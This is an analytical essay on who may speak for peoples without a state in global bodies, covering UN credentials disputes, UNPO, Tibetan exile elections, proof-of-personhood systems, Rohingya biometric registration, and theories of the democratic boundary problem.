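A delegation to the General Assembly needs credentials from its head of state, head of government or foreign minister. For each session, the Assembly appoints a new nine-member Credentials Committee, which by custom includes China, Russia and the United States. The committee examines the credentials, and the Assembly votes on its report. When two authorities claim to govern the same member state, a 1950 resolution asks the UN to consider the purposes of the Charter and the circumstances of the case, which gives the committee very wide discretion.

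Deciding which government represents a state is rarely very difficult after an invasion. When Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, the emir's government moved to Saudi Arabia and kept Kuwait's seat at the United Nations. Coups and civil wars are harder because both claimants come from the state itself.

Kyaw Moe Tun became Myanmar's ambassador to the United Nations under the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi, which the army overthrew on 1 February 2021. On 26 February he asked the General Assembly to help end the coup, and the army dismissed him the next day. It later named a former officer, Aung Thurein, to replace him. Lawmakers who had won seats in the 2020 election formed a rival National Unity Government, which kept Kyaw Moe Tun as ambassador.

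In December 2021 the Credentials Committee put off its decision, and the Assembly accepted the delay. Under the UN's rules of procedure, if another member disputes a delegate's credentials, the delegate keeps the seat provisionally, with full rights, until the Assembly decides, so deferral favours whoever already has the seat.

Kyaw Moe Tun's authority goes back to an election, although the authorities barred most Rohingya from voting in it. The National Unity Government can dismiss him, but Myanmar's voters have had no free election since then to replace that government. The army bases its claim on controlling the capital and much of the country, but armed groups hold large areas, so neither side governs everyone it claims to represent. The army also held an election in December 2025 and January 2026, but only in areas it controlled, and the party it backed won.

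Other international bodies do not have to follow the Assembly. In February 2022 the International Court of Justice let the army's delegation speak for Myanmar in the genocide case over the Rohingya, although Myanmar's representative in New York was from the other side of the country's civil war.

Afghanistan's delegate has a weaker claim than Myanmar's. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, and President Ashraf Ghani fled. His UN ambassador left the post that December, and Naseer Ahmad Faiq, a diplomat at the mission, took charge. The government that appointed them no longer exists, so nobody can instruct Faiq, and replacing him would require persuading the Assembly to accept someone else. The Taliban named their candidate, Suhail Shaheen, in September 2021. They control nearly all of the country but have never held a national election, and they exclude women from most public life. Russia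 became the first state to recognize their government in July 2025.

By the end of 2024 the Assembly had deferred both decisions in four successive sessions. Credentials last only one session, so the committee for the session that opened in September 2026 has to examine both seats again. Deferring a decision avoids rewarding a seizure of power, which is a respectable reason to do it. But it leaves Afghanistan with a vote that nobody in the country authorized, and giving the seat to the Taliban would give it to people Afghans did not choose either.

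### The Sahrawi Republic in the African Union

The Polisario Front proclaimed the Sahrawi Arab Democratic Republic in Western Sahara in 1976. The Organization of African Unity admitted the republic in 1982, and Morocco left in protest two years later. The republic was a founding member of the African Union, which replaced that organization in 2002. Morocco joined the union in 2017 without recognizing the republic, so the union now has two members that claim Western Sahara.

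The republic has one of 55 votes in the African Union and none at the UN, where the Polisario takes part in talks on Western Sahara as a party to the dispute. Both organizations face the same situation in the territory, but their admission rules differ. A simple majority of African member states can admit a new member, and in 1982 about half of them already recognized the republic. At the UN, a single veto can block an application. In October 2025 the Security Council endorsed Morocco's proposal for autonomy under its sovereignty as the basis for talks, which makes UN membership even less likely.

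A Polisario congress chooses the movement's leader, who is also the republic's president, and a later congress can replace him. Sahrawis in the refugee camps in Algeria are well placed to take part, but those in Moroccan-controlled Western Sahara cannot do so openly. Morocco responds that Sahrawis under its control vote in its elections, and it sends elected Sahrawi officials to UN meetings as their representatives. Candidates in those elections cannot campaign for independence, however.

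### Tibetan elections in exile

The Dalai Lama introduced a parliament in exile in 1960 and gave up his own political role in 2011. Voters now elect 45 members of parliament and the political head of the administration, the Sikyong, for five-year terms. According to the International Campaign for Tibet's *CTA preliminary election results demonstrate Tibetan commitment to democracy* (2026), any Tibetan aged 18 or over who lives outside Tibet may vote. Tibet Times adds that registering to vote requires the Green Book, which records the holder's voluntary payments to the administration.

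Everyone has one vote for Sikyong. The parliamentary seats follow a more complicated plan:

| Seats | Number | Who elects them |
|---|---|---|
| Ü-Tsang, Kham and Amdo, the traditional provinces of Tibet | 10 each | Tibetans in India and Nepal, by province of origin |
| Gelug, Kagyu, Nyingma, Sakya and Bon, the religious schools | 2 each | Clergy of each school |
| Europe | 2 | Tibetans living there |
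| The Americas | 2 | Tibetans living there |
| Australasia and the rest of Asia | 1 | Tibetans living there |

Monks and nuns therefore vote both as members of a religious school and as residents, while lay Tibetans vote only as residents. The Tibet Times article argues that this breaks the promise of equality in the exiles' charter.

The difference between regions is larger. In early 2026 the register had 56,749 voters in the Indian subcontinent and 34,293 elsewhere. Excluding the religious seats, there are about 1,900 registered voters per seat in the subcontinent and 6,900 per seat elsewhere. Tibetans outside the subcontinent are 38% of the electorate but choose 14% of these seats. This allocation of seats dates from a time when nearly all exiles lived in India and Nepal, and many have since moved to Europe and North America.

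Participation has fallen sharply since 2021. The 2021 figures come from the Central Tibetan Administration. The 2026 figures come from the Office of Tibet's *Election Commission Declares Elected Members of 18th Tibetan Parliament in Exile* (2026), which also provides the counts used to calculate the February turnout.

| Round | Registered | Voted | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021, Sikyong and parliament | 83,080 | 63,991 | 77.02% |
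| February 2026, first round for both | 91,073 | 51,140 | 56.15% |
| April 2026, parliament only | 91,073 | 41,638 | 45.71% |

The last round is a poor comparison with 2021 because the race for Sikyong was already over. A candidate who gets more than 60% in the first round wins without a second, and the Central Tibetan Administration (2026) declared the incumbent, Penpa Tsering, elected in February with 61.025%. He won with about 3,100 fewer votes than in 2021. Turnout in February, when the top post was at stake, was already 21 points below the 2021 figure. Tibet Express' *EC Announces Final Results of 2026 Tibetan Parliamentary Election Amid Lower Turnout* (2026) lists disillusionment with exile politics among the causes of the lower turnout.

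Observers from the Asian Network for Free Elections watched the April round in India and judged it credible, according to the International Campaign for Tibet's *ICT election observation mission report validates free and fair Tibetan elections* (2026). The campaign supports the Tibetan cause and was a partner in the mission, but 17 of the 45 members elected in 2026 are new, which is also good evidence of real competition.

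For Tibetans in exile, the administration passes the test well. Voters authorized it and can remove its leaders, and no other exile body has a comparable mandate. Its claim to speak for Tibetans inside Tibet has a different basis, because none of the about 7 million Tibetans counted in China's 2020 census can vote in these elections. Even the 30 seats named after Tibet's provinces belong to exiles whose families came from there. If a global body gave the administration weight for all 7 million, each ballot cast in February 2026 would represent nearly 140 people.

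Beijing claims to represent Tibetans through the institutions of the People's Republic and allows no competitive election in which they could reject that claim, so their silence is not evidence for either side. Many may well prefer the exile leadership, as devotion to the Dalai Lama inside Tibet suggests, but revering a religious leader is different from voting for a parliament. The exile elections could justify giving the administration the exiles' own weight, and perhaps a right to speak about Tibet as a whole, but not the weight of Tibetans inside Tibet, whom it cannot consult.

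### How UNPO works

Exiles from Estonia, Tibet and the Uyghur region of China came up with the idea for UNPO in the late 1980s, together with Michael van Walt van Praag, a legal adviser to the Dalai Lama. Representatives of 15 movements founded it at the Peace Palace in The Hague in February 1991, according to UNPO's *The organisation goal*. The founding members included Armenia, Taiwan, the Crimean Tatars, Australian Aboriginals and West Papua.

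UNPO's covenant, as amended in 2023, opens membership to any nation or people "not adequately represented at the United Nations" (UNPO, 2018). A people must share a common heritage, which may be historical, ethnic, linguistic, religious or territorial, and want to be identified as a people. It joins through a representative body, such as a government, party or liberation movement, that has democratic leadership and rejects violence. The body must also be recognized by "a substantial section" of the people. This can be much less than a majority, so two rival bodies could both qualify.

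According to UNPO's *Current members*, the secretariat investigates each applicant for a non-refundable fee of €1,000, and the process takes 6 to 12 months. The Presidency, a board of 11, then decides, and the General Assembly must ratify its decision by a simple majority. Existing members hear of an application in advance and may object. The Presidency must also ensure that a newcomer does not harm their interests. This gives peoples whom states exclude from the UN some power to block others from joining UNPO.

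Each delegation has one vote in UNPO's General Assembly if it has paid its yearly fee of €3,000. The Assembly meets every year and elects the Presidency every two years, most recently in August 2026. The Annobonese, who come from an island of a few thousand people in Equatorial Guinea, have the same vote as the Oromo of Ethiopia, who number in the tens of millions. UNPO thus gives peoples equal votes regardless of their size, as the UN does for states.

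UNPO has variously described its membership as over 40 and more than 45 peoples, but a list of current members has 38 names. They include Taiwan, Somaliland, Tibet, Catalans, Afrikaners, Guam and the District of Columbia. UNPO says the peoples it represents number over 300 million, which would be about 3.6% of the world's population. That total includes everyone in each group, and most of them have probably never heard of the organization.

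UNPO has little money for such a large constituency. Its *Internal year statement* (2025), which covers the Belgian entity, records turnover of €441,973 in 2024, a surplus of €747 and reserves of €15,310. If all 38 members paid in full, their fees would total €114,000, about a quarter of that turnover. The rest has to come from projects that members or outside donors pay for. Past and present donors include the foreign ministries of Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway. According to UNPO's *ANBI informatie*, the Dutch foundation that supports the members employs five people.

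### Members that later joined the UN

Six former members of UNPO now have seats at the UN: Estonia and Latvia (1991), Armenia and Georgia (1992), Palau (1994) and East Timor (2002). UNPO counts it as a success that many members have found "a formal seat for their people". But more than 60 members have left or been suspended, about nine in ten of them without getting a UN seat.

The six are also weak evidence that UNPO helped. Twelve republics of the Soviet Union joined the UN for the first time between September 1991 and July 1992. Only four had been in UNPO, and Lithuania, which had not, joined on the same day as Estonia and Latvia, which had. Tatarstan and Chechnya were also in UNPO, but they were not full Soviet republics, and neither has a UN seat. In all fourteen cases, UN membership matched legal status inside the Soviet Union, regardless of UNPO membership.

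Palau was part of a Pacific territory that the United States administered for the UN. Micronesia and the Marshall Islands, from the same territory, joined the UN three years before Palau, without UNPO. East Timor became independent after the UN ran a referendum there in 1999. Indonesia accepted the referendum only after its long-time ruler, Suharto, had fallen. UNPO may have given these movements useful training and contacts, but in each case something else made independence possible.

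Georgia's case also shows what happens to a people who want to leave the new state they live in. Georgia and its region of Abkhazia were both members of UNPO for almost a year. Georgia joined the UN on 31 July 1992, and two weeks later war broke out between Georgia and Abkhazia. Georgia's delegation has spoken for Abkhazia at the UN since then, although Georgia has not governed it for most of that time.

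### Objections from states and rival spokesmen

States object to UNPO mainly because they see its members as separatists, and sometimes as terrorists. But under the covenant, self-determination includes autonomy and federalism as well as independence. The Gagauz in Moldova and the Moro in the Philippines accepted autonomy deals short of statehood and then left UNPO.

The charge that some UNPO members are violent is harder to dismiss. In 2011 Ethiopia's parliament listed the Oromo Liberation Front and the Ogaden National Liberation Front as terrorist organizations. Both had fought the government, and both represented their peoples in UNPO, whose covenant requires non-violence. Ethiopia took them off the list in 2018. UNPO can act against members, and in 1993 it suspended the movement for Khalistan, a proposed Sikh state in India, about six months after admitting it.

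In April 2017 UN guards removed Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur leader who has served on UNPO's Presidency, from a session of the Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues. Wu Hongbo, the Chinese official who then headed the UN department responsible for the forum, later said on Chinese state television that he had ordered the removal to defend China's interests.

Disputes over who speaks for a people can also arise among its own organizations. The West Papua Human Rights Center holds West Papua's place in UNPO, but a group of Melanesian governments recognizes the United Liberation Movement for West Papua, which three independence movements merged to form in 2014. Two men now claim to chair the United Liberation Movement. Indonesia, which governs the territory, rejects them all.

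A UNPO member can be far removed from the people it represents. The Catalans are represented by Assemblea, a civic association that campaigns for independence. Assemblea (2026) reports that its national secretariat appointed Ariadna Heinz as its representative before UNPO's members elected her to the Presidency. The association can replace her, but other Catalans cannot. Catalans elect a parliament, in which parties favouring independence lost their majority in 2024. Somaliland, by contrast, belongs to UNPO through its government, which its voters have replaced in elections.

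UNPO has two partial remedies. Its secretariat may work with other non-violent groups from a member people, including groups with different political aims. The Presidency can also open an examination if a member organization stops being representative, whereas the Arctic Council has no procedure for removing RAIPON. But UNPO then has to find out what that people thinks, and its five employees cannot run a poll and often cannot safely visit the country.

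## Identity documents and proof of personhood

UNPO needs someone to speak for each of its member peoples. Giving equal weight to each of the world's 8.2 billion people, instead of weighting states, would avoid the dispute over who that should be, because people could vote or answer questions themselves. But the organizer must then stop anyone from taking part twice, because someone with ten accounts would otherwise have ten times the weight of someone with one.

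Proof of personhood is a way to show that an account belongs to one unique human, with or without revealing who that person is. An identity document is only partly sufficient for this because it is designed to establish who someone is.

| | Meaning | Who might have it, and what they might lack |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | An official record shows who the person is | A Rohingya refugee with an official refugee card, who has no nationality |
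| Nationality | A state considers the person its national | A citizens' child whose birth nobody registered, who has no proof of identity |
| Uniqueness | The person has not enrolled before | Someone whose iris matches no earlier scan, who has given no name |
| Eligibility | The rules allow the person to take part | A stateless adult in a poll open to all adults, who has no papers |

A passport is evidence of legal identity and nationality, but not of uniqueness. A dual citizen can enrol once with each passport, and neither document shows that she has used the other.

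### How many people lack papers

More than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global Progress in Identification*. The figure was 850 million in 2021 and just over 1 billion in 2017. More than half of these people are children whose births nobody registered. In most regions nearly all adults have identity documents, but in sub-Saharan Africa only about 80% do. In Niger, the rate is up to 20 percentage points higher for men than for women. A much larger group, 2.9 billion people, has no access to a digital ID that works for online transactions, so an online vote that required one would exclude about a third of the world.

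UNICEF (2024) estimated that 150 million children under five had no registered birth, and that more than 50 million others were registered but had no birth certificate. Few votes would include children this young, but those who never get papers will still lack documents to prove their identity when they are adults.

Stateless people often have identity papers. UNHCR's *Access to territory, registration and documentation* reports that in 9 of 17 reporting countries, more than 75% of stateless people held legally recognized identity documents in 2025, up from 7 of 17 a year earlier. This is encouraging but weak evidence about stateless people worldwide. Only 17 countries reported on documents, while UNHCR has stateless population figures from 100, and governments that issue papers may be more willing to report on them. The result also gives each country equal weight, whether it has a few hundred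 stateless residents or a million.

### Four methods

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to check whether someone has enrolled before: existing documents, biometrics and vouching. It proposes a credential that uses any of these at enrolment and then protects the holder's privacy. The paper is mainly about AI systems that pose as people online, but it also mentions public consultations on how AI systems should behave, which a few people with many accounts could distort.

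| Method | Who issues it | What stops duplicates | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government document | A state | The state's limit of one per person, which does not apply across states | People without papers, and noncitizens where only citizens qualify |
| Biometric check | A company, government or aid agency | Comparison with everyone already enrolled | People who cannot reach a scanner, are too young or refuse |
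| Vouching | A network that trusts its existing members | Analysis of who vouches for whom | People who know no members |
| Personhood credential | Any trusted body | One credential per person from each issuer | Anyone whom the issuer's enrolment method shuts out |

A service enrols someone with a modern passport by reading the chip, checking a digital signature that shows which government issued it, and recording that the passport has been used. A photograph of a document is much less reliable, since AI tools can fake both the card and a selfie of its supposed owner. Some governments restrict their best documents to citizens. According to Nationality For All, Bangladesh does this with its biometric identity card, so Rohingya refugees there could not enrol with it.

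The best-known biometric system is World, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its scanner, the Orb, photographs a person's face and eyes. World says the images distinguish people without identifying them. The system looks for a match among earlier scans and, if it finds none, issues a World ID that the person keeps in a phone app. World says it stores no names, images or biometric templates, but the system must retain some data derived from each iris to compare with later scans.

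Nearly everyone has a usable iris or fingerprint, so biometrics could in principle reach far more people than passports do. World has not come close to that reach. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that, by the company's count, about 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID by April 2026. That is 0.2% of the world's population. In February, the trade publication Biometric Update reported that World's app had nearly 40 million users, but that just over 17 million people had been verified by a scan.

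Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea are among the places that have banned World or taken enforcement action against it, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*. Kenya's data protection authority found that the company had not assessed the privacy risks before it began scanning irises, and that paying people in cryptocurrency for their scans broke the rule that they must give such data voluntarily. In January 2026 the authority confirmed that the company had deleted Kenyans' biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *World’s iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another*.

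World changed its strategy in 2026. After an upgrade that spring, a World ID no longer depended on a single device, and people could recover a lost one. After layoffs, the company announced that it would shrink in most markets and concentrate on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea (Biometric Update, *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*). Few adults in these rich countries lack papers, so World is retreating from the places where an iris scan could do most to replace missing documents. In October it launched tools for banks, including one that checks whether an AI agent acts for a verified person (Singal 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). Such tools can be useful to a bank even if most people never enrol, but they would not work for a global vote under those conditions.

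Vouching starts with a small group of members whom the organizers have checked through documents, biometrics or meetings in person. These members vouch for people they know, and newcomers with enough support can vouch for others. Adler and colleagues think this works well for showing that a person exists but less well for showing that the person is unique, because someone with separate social circles could get a credential from each. A stateless community whose members know one another could enrol quickly, but only if one of them is already a trusted member of the network. Some networks might also check payment records and phone use for signs of fraud, which would count against people without papers. In World Bank interviews, 41% of adults without papers said they could not buy a SIM card.

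Before issuing a personhood credential, the issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who does not already have one from that issuer. The holder then keeps the credential on their device. When a website requests it, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the holder has a valid credential without revealing which one. The website receives a pseudonym that works only there, so it can refuse a second account. Neither the issuer nor other websites can trace what the holder does, even if they share their records. Credentials also expire or require periodic checks, which makes them harder to sell or steal.

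Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, because a single one would have too much power over who can go online. Each person could then hold several credentials, up to a limit. That is a sensible compromise for a discussion forum, where the aim is to stop one person from running thousands of accounts, but it doesn't suit a vote in which everyone should count equally. Someone who qualifies with three issuers could vote three times, and the privacy protections would prevent the organizer from noticing. People with identity documents, smartphones and a nearby scanner would qualify with the most issuers. Accepting only one issuer would solve this, but that issuer would then decide who has a vote.

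### How much weight a check can remove

Suppose one person in ten is undocumented, as the World Bank estimates, and a check rejects 1% of documented people and 30% of undocumented people (both rejection rates are invented).

| Per 100 people | Documented | Undocumented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Rejected | 0.9 | 3 | 3.9 |
| Accepted | 89.1 | 7 | 96.1 |
| Share of weight | 92.7% | 7.3% | 100% |

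Undocumented people's share falls from 10% to 7.28%, a loss of 27%. The loss is slightly smaller than their 30% rejection rate because the check also rejects a few documented people. Documented people's share rises by 3%. The check accepts 96.1% of people overall, but more than three-quarters of those it rejects come from the undocumented tenth of the population.

The three in ten undocumented people who are not accepted have no weight, while each of the other seven has slightly more than an equal share. The organizer could restore the group's weight to 10% by counting each accepted undocumented person as 1.43 people and each accepted documented person as 1.01. But this assumes that the undocumented people who are accepted think like those who are not, who may be poorer or more isolated. It also requires knowing which accounts belong to undocumented people, which personhood credentials are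 designed to conceal.

### Duplicates or exclusion

A looser check would exclude fewer real people but admit more duplicates. Suppose, again with invented rates, that it rejects 0.1% of documented people and 5% of undocumented people, and that 2% of documented people open a second account. There would be 101.2 accounts for every 100 people, and undocumented people would have 9.4% of the weight. They would have less weight than under the strict check only if there were more than 31 duplicate accounts for every 100 people.

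This favours the looser check if the duplicates are spread among many people, but one person or organization could control them all. Bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to an American government consultation on internet rules in 2017, according to Adler and colleagues. World had verified about that many people by April 2026. Strict checks therefore matter most when people can enrol remotely and somebody has a strong reason to cheat.

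For biometric checks, the trade-off gets worse as more people enrol, because the system has to compare each newcomer with everyone already in it. If *f* is the chance that one comparison wrongly finds a match, *N* is the number of people already enrolled, and errors are independent, then:

chance of wrongly rejecting a newcomer = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or roughly *f* × *N* when the result is small

With 8 billion people enrolled, keeping a new applicant's chance of a false match to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 800 billion comparisons. The operator can reduce false matches by requiring a closer resemblance between scans, but then more people who enrol twice will go undetected. Accuracy can also differ between groups, so some groups may face more errors than others.

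### Rohingya refugees and consent

In June 2018 UNHCR and the government of Bangladesh began a very large joint registration of Rohingya refugees, collecting fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. The government then issued "Smart Cards", which refugees needed to get food, health care and other aid.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) draws on interviews with 24 refugees. All but one said staff had told them to register for the card without mentioning that Myanmar might receive their data. Refugees got an English-only receipt with a box recording whether the data could go to Myanmar's government. Three of the 24 could read English, and one of them found that staff had ticked "yes" without asking him. The one refugee whom staff did ask said he agreed because he thought he wouldn't get the card if he refused.

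Between 2018 and 2021, Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 refugees' names, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. Myanmar approved about 42,000. Human Rights Watch spoke to 21 refugees on the approved list, all of whom had gone into hiding because they feared Bangladesh would force them back. Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to return by the time of the Human Rights Watch report. UNHCR said it had not drawn up the lists, but confirmed that from 2019 they contained data from the joint registration.

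UNHCR denied any wrongdoing. Its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) says that staff counselled refugees in their own languages, asked them separately and expressly about sharing data with Myanmar, and confirmed each family's consent at least twice before taking a signature. It also says that families who refused got the same services. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had found no harm to refugees from the sharing, but conceded that some might have needed a fuller explanation.

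The interviews cannot show how many refugees did not consent, because the sample was small and 21 of the 24 were on the approved list, so they may not be typical. But UNHCR did not say how many refused, the most useful figure for judging its account. The 830,000 names equal about 94% of the 880,000 refugees it reported in 2021, although some of the data came from Bangladesh's own earlier registration. Refugees had protested in 2018 partly because they feared their data would help to send them back, so it is hard to believe that nearly all of them then freely agreed to give it to Myanmar.

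The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) reports that between 300 and 400 families lost food aid and cooking fuel after they refused to give fingerprints and iris scans. Many of them had lived in the camps since the early 1990s. UNHCR replied that biometrics prevent fraud and help keep donors' confidence. Privacy International, a campaign group, objected that consent is not free if people can lose life-saving services by refusing. Kenya's regulator had reached a similar conclusion about cryptocurrency payments, and people are under much more pressure to consent when they need the food.

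UNHCR's *Privacy Notice* for Bangladesh bases the agency's use of refugees' data on its mandate, not on consent, and warns that refugees who object may be deregistered and lose aid. It also promises that neither UNHCR nor Bangladesh will share the data with Myanmar unless conditions there are suitable and the refugee has chosen to return. UNHCR traces this promise to its 2018 agreement with Bangladesh. But that agreement was already in force when Bangladesh sent Myanmar the lists of refugees, and in 2021 UNHCR itself considered conditions in Myanmar unsuitable for return. Refugees therefore have good reason to doubt the promise.

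The data has also acquired new uses. Bangladesh's Election Commission wanted it to keep refugees off the voter rolls but still had no access in August 2025, according to bdnews24's *EC still unable to access 'Rohingya database'* (2025). The commission is among the authorities that will get access under a new arrangement for 2026, which UNHCR explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities*. Keeping noncitizens off the rolls is a legitimate aim, but doing so will now involve a database that refugees joined to get food. Bangladesh and UNHCR can identify most refugees in the camps by their fingerprints, but the refugees could not elect their own leaders in 2025, according to UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Bangladesh* (2026).

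Personhood credentials would stop an issuer from tracing how refugees voted, but the issuer might still hold enrolment records that a government could demand. Refugees' consent would be more credible if a separate body handled enrolment for a global vote, kept as little data as possible and had no control over aid.

### Sampling people in person

A survey can give people equal weight without a global identity system. The organizer randomly selects places, then households, then one person in each household, and an interviewer meets that person. Nobody can volunteer, so opening extra accounts doesn't raise anyone's chance of selection. Someone with two homes has about twice the usual chance, but the interviewer can ask about second homes and the organizer can halve that person's weight. The interviewer doesn't need to see identity documents, and the organizer can delete names and addresses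 after checking the fieldwork.

The World Bank's figures show that surveys can reach people without identity documents. According to its data catalogue, since 2022 its estimates of adults who lack an official ID have come mainly from interviews, while those for children rely on UNICEF's birth registration data. The interviews could not have included these adults if an official ID had been required to take part.

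But most people would have no chance to speak, because a survey includes only those selected for it. It can also miss the same people a census misses, and a government can keep interviewers away. Surveys also include few people from small groups. A random sample of 10,000 people from the whole world would include only about five stateless people, based on UNHCR's count of 4.5 million, which is too few to show much about what stateless people want.

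## Do groups without a state have a claim to weight of their own?

A random sample or a worldwide vote can give every person the same weight, but it gives none to a people as a group. Whether groups without a state should have weight of their own depends on why anyone has a claim to a say. Political philosophers call the question of who should have a say the boundary problem. A vote cannot settle it, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. The UN avoids this regress by letting existing members admit new ones, but that does not show that the people they leave out have no claim.

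In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini treats two principles as the leading answers to that question. One gives a say to everyone a decision affects. The other, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to everyone who is subject to the decision, and it also underlies the case against votes for emigrants. The arguments for giving weight to peoples or to states rest on other grounds.

### Everyone affected

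The political philosopher Robert Goodin defends the widest franchise. The argument he published in 2007, which Goodin (2011) restates in *Democratically Binding*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone whose interests a decision will probably affect should have a say in it.
2. Whom a decision affects depends on the agenda and the result, and those depend on who votes. To avoid this circle, the rule must include everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect.
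3. Almost every body that takes decisions could take one that affects almost anyone in the world.
4. So everyone in the world should have a vote on everything.

On this view, a stateless Rohingya has the same claim as a French citizen, because none of its premises depends on nationality. Goodin admits that such a franchise may be politically impossible, and even undesirable while people care so little about strangers. He also thinks that including too many people does no harm, since those with nothing at stake would vote at random. But he concedes in a footnote that non-random votes would be a concern. Outsiders voting on the use of indigenous land might well lean towards cheaper timber or minerals.

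David Miller disputes the first premise in a chapter of Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022). He argues that people affected by a decision can usually demand consideration of their interests, but not a vote. For example, job applicants have a great deal at stake in a hiring decision, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee.

The example works because a selection committee has a duty to be impartial. Delegates to the UN General Assembly have no such duty, since each represents a government. If nobody is obliged to consider a group's interests, the group has a much better claim to speak and vote for itself.

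### Everyone subject to a rule

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, starts from coercion instead of interests:

1. Political power is democratically legitimate only if its holders justify it to everyone they subject to coercion, through institutions in which those people can take part.
2. A state's border controls subject foreigners as well as citizens to coercion.
3. So a state must justify its border controls democratically to foreigners as well as citizens.

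The same reasoning applies to other laws. A stateless resident can go to prison for breaking the criminal law just as a citizen can, so she has a claim to a say in making it.

Critics dispute the second premise. Abizadeh counts a Zambian who never intends to visit the United States as subject to its border controls, because American officials would use force if she tried to cross illegally. Miller, in Bowman's collection, thinks that rules give a person a claim to inclusion only if they actually shape her life. Abizadeh replies that a slave who has no wish to leave a kind master is still subject to the master's will. Stateless residents meet Miller's test too, because the law where they live determines whether they may work, travel or own land, so the dispute matters little for them.

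A more serious difficulty is that most General Assembly resolutions coerce nobody. The argument gives stateless people a strong claim against the state they live in, but it gives them a claim against global bodies only when those bodies make rules that states enforce. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude that even the best account of being subject to the law has serious problems, and they suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected principle.

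### Peoples

Both arguments give a say to individuals. The case for giving one to peoples draws on two books that Rosen reviewed together in *The Right To Be Different*. They are *Indigenous Peoples in International Law* (1996) by the legal scholar James Anaya and *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) by the philosopher Will Kymlicka. Combined and applied to global decisions, their views give this argument:

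1. All peoples have a right to self-determination, as the UN's two human rights covenants of 1966 state.
2. A people need not be the whole population of a state. Anaya argues that human communities overlap, and that indigenous communities hold the right too.
3. A people that governs itself should have representatives in any body that can change its powers of self-government.
4. Some global decisions can change those powers.
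5. So a people without a state should have a say of its own in those decisions.

Kymlicka cares about peoples because individuals choose how to live from options that their language and culture make available. A state can stay out of religion, but it has to run its schools and courts in some language, so it always favours somebody's culture. He therefore supports protecting a minority nation from the larger society's decisions, but not letting its leaders restrict their own members' freedom. In *Participation in International Governance and the Logic of Self-Determination*, Jones (2024) argues that self-determination changes form over time to remedy domination, and that it now supports a collective right of indigenous peoples to take part in international governance.

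The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that the right in the first premise is as broad as many nationalists think. In a 1997 article that Crooked Timber (2007) summarizes, he argues that a group may secede only if it has suffered a serious injustice and failed to get a remedy. A general right to secede would give governments a reason to refuse autonomy to their regions. Giving weight to indigenous peoples could create a similar incentive. If recognizing these peoples gave them a vote against their government, more governments would deny having any, as India and China already do.

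Michel Seymour replies in *Secession as a Remedial Right* (2007) that self-determination includes more than secession. He agrees with Buchanan that nations may leave unilaterally only as a remedy, but holds that they always have a right to govern themselves inside the state, and that refusing this is one of the injustices that can justify leaving. This gives a government that wants to keep a region a reason to grant it autonomy. The answer is good on secession but less complete on weight, because a government still gains by denying that a people exists unless some independent body decides who qualifies.

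### States

The case for states as the units of weight is older. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote in 1758 that a small republic is as sovereign as a powerful kingdom, just as a dwarf is as much a man as a giant. Article 2 of the UN Charter bases the organization on the sovereign equality of its members. A full version of the argument also needs premises about what states can do:

1. States are legally equal, and none has authority over another.
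2. A global decision achieves little unless somebody with authority over a population carries it out.
3. Only a state's government has that authority and can appoint a representative who commits the state.
4. So weight should go to states, in equal amounts.

States can clearly authorize people to speak for them. Diplomats know which officials can sign a delegate's credentials, and serious disputes affect only a few of the UN's 193 seats. With other groups, it is often hard to tell a representative from a self-appointed spokesman. West Papua's independence movement, for example, has two rival chairmen. A foreign government can also use a minority for its own ends, as Germany did in the League of Nations era.

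A government is also responsible for what it votes for. If it supports a climate target, it has to pass laws, raise money and explain itself if it falls short. A delegation without taxes or courts could vote for expensive measures and leave the work to others.

Giving groups without a state their own weight also risks letting them secede by procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anyone who takes a minority's claim to self-government seriously will struggle to avoid the question of independence. A region with its own vote in a global body would already have a central part of statehood, without having negotiated its borders, its share of the debt or the rights of minorities inside it. The United States expressed a similar fear in August 2026, when it objected to "quasi-sovereign" status for indigenous peoples.

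States also have the advantage of being territorial. Goodin explains in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) that it made sense for neighbours to decide things together, because they usually deal with one another more often, more deeply and on more subjects than strangers do. He thinks globalization has weakened this reason, because decisions now affect so many people far away. Decisions about trade and war do, but decisions about schools and policing do so much less.

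The argument from responsibility is weak because it assumes that only a state's government can carry out decisions. Taiwan runs its own hospitals and borders, and Somaliland collects its own taxes. The governments in Beijing and Mogadishu cannot do these things there. Responsibility is therefore a reason to give weight to unrecognized polities that govern. Holder makes a deeper objection in *Self-Determination as a Basic Human Right*, arguing that the rights of states rest on the same human right to self-determination that peoples have. If she is correct, states cannot consistently rely on that right themselves and deny it to indigenous peoples.

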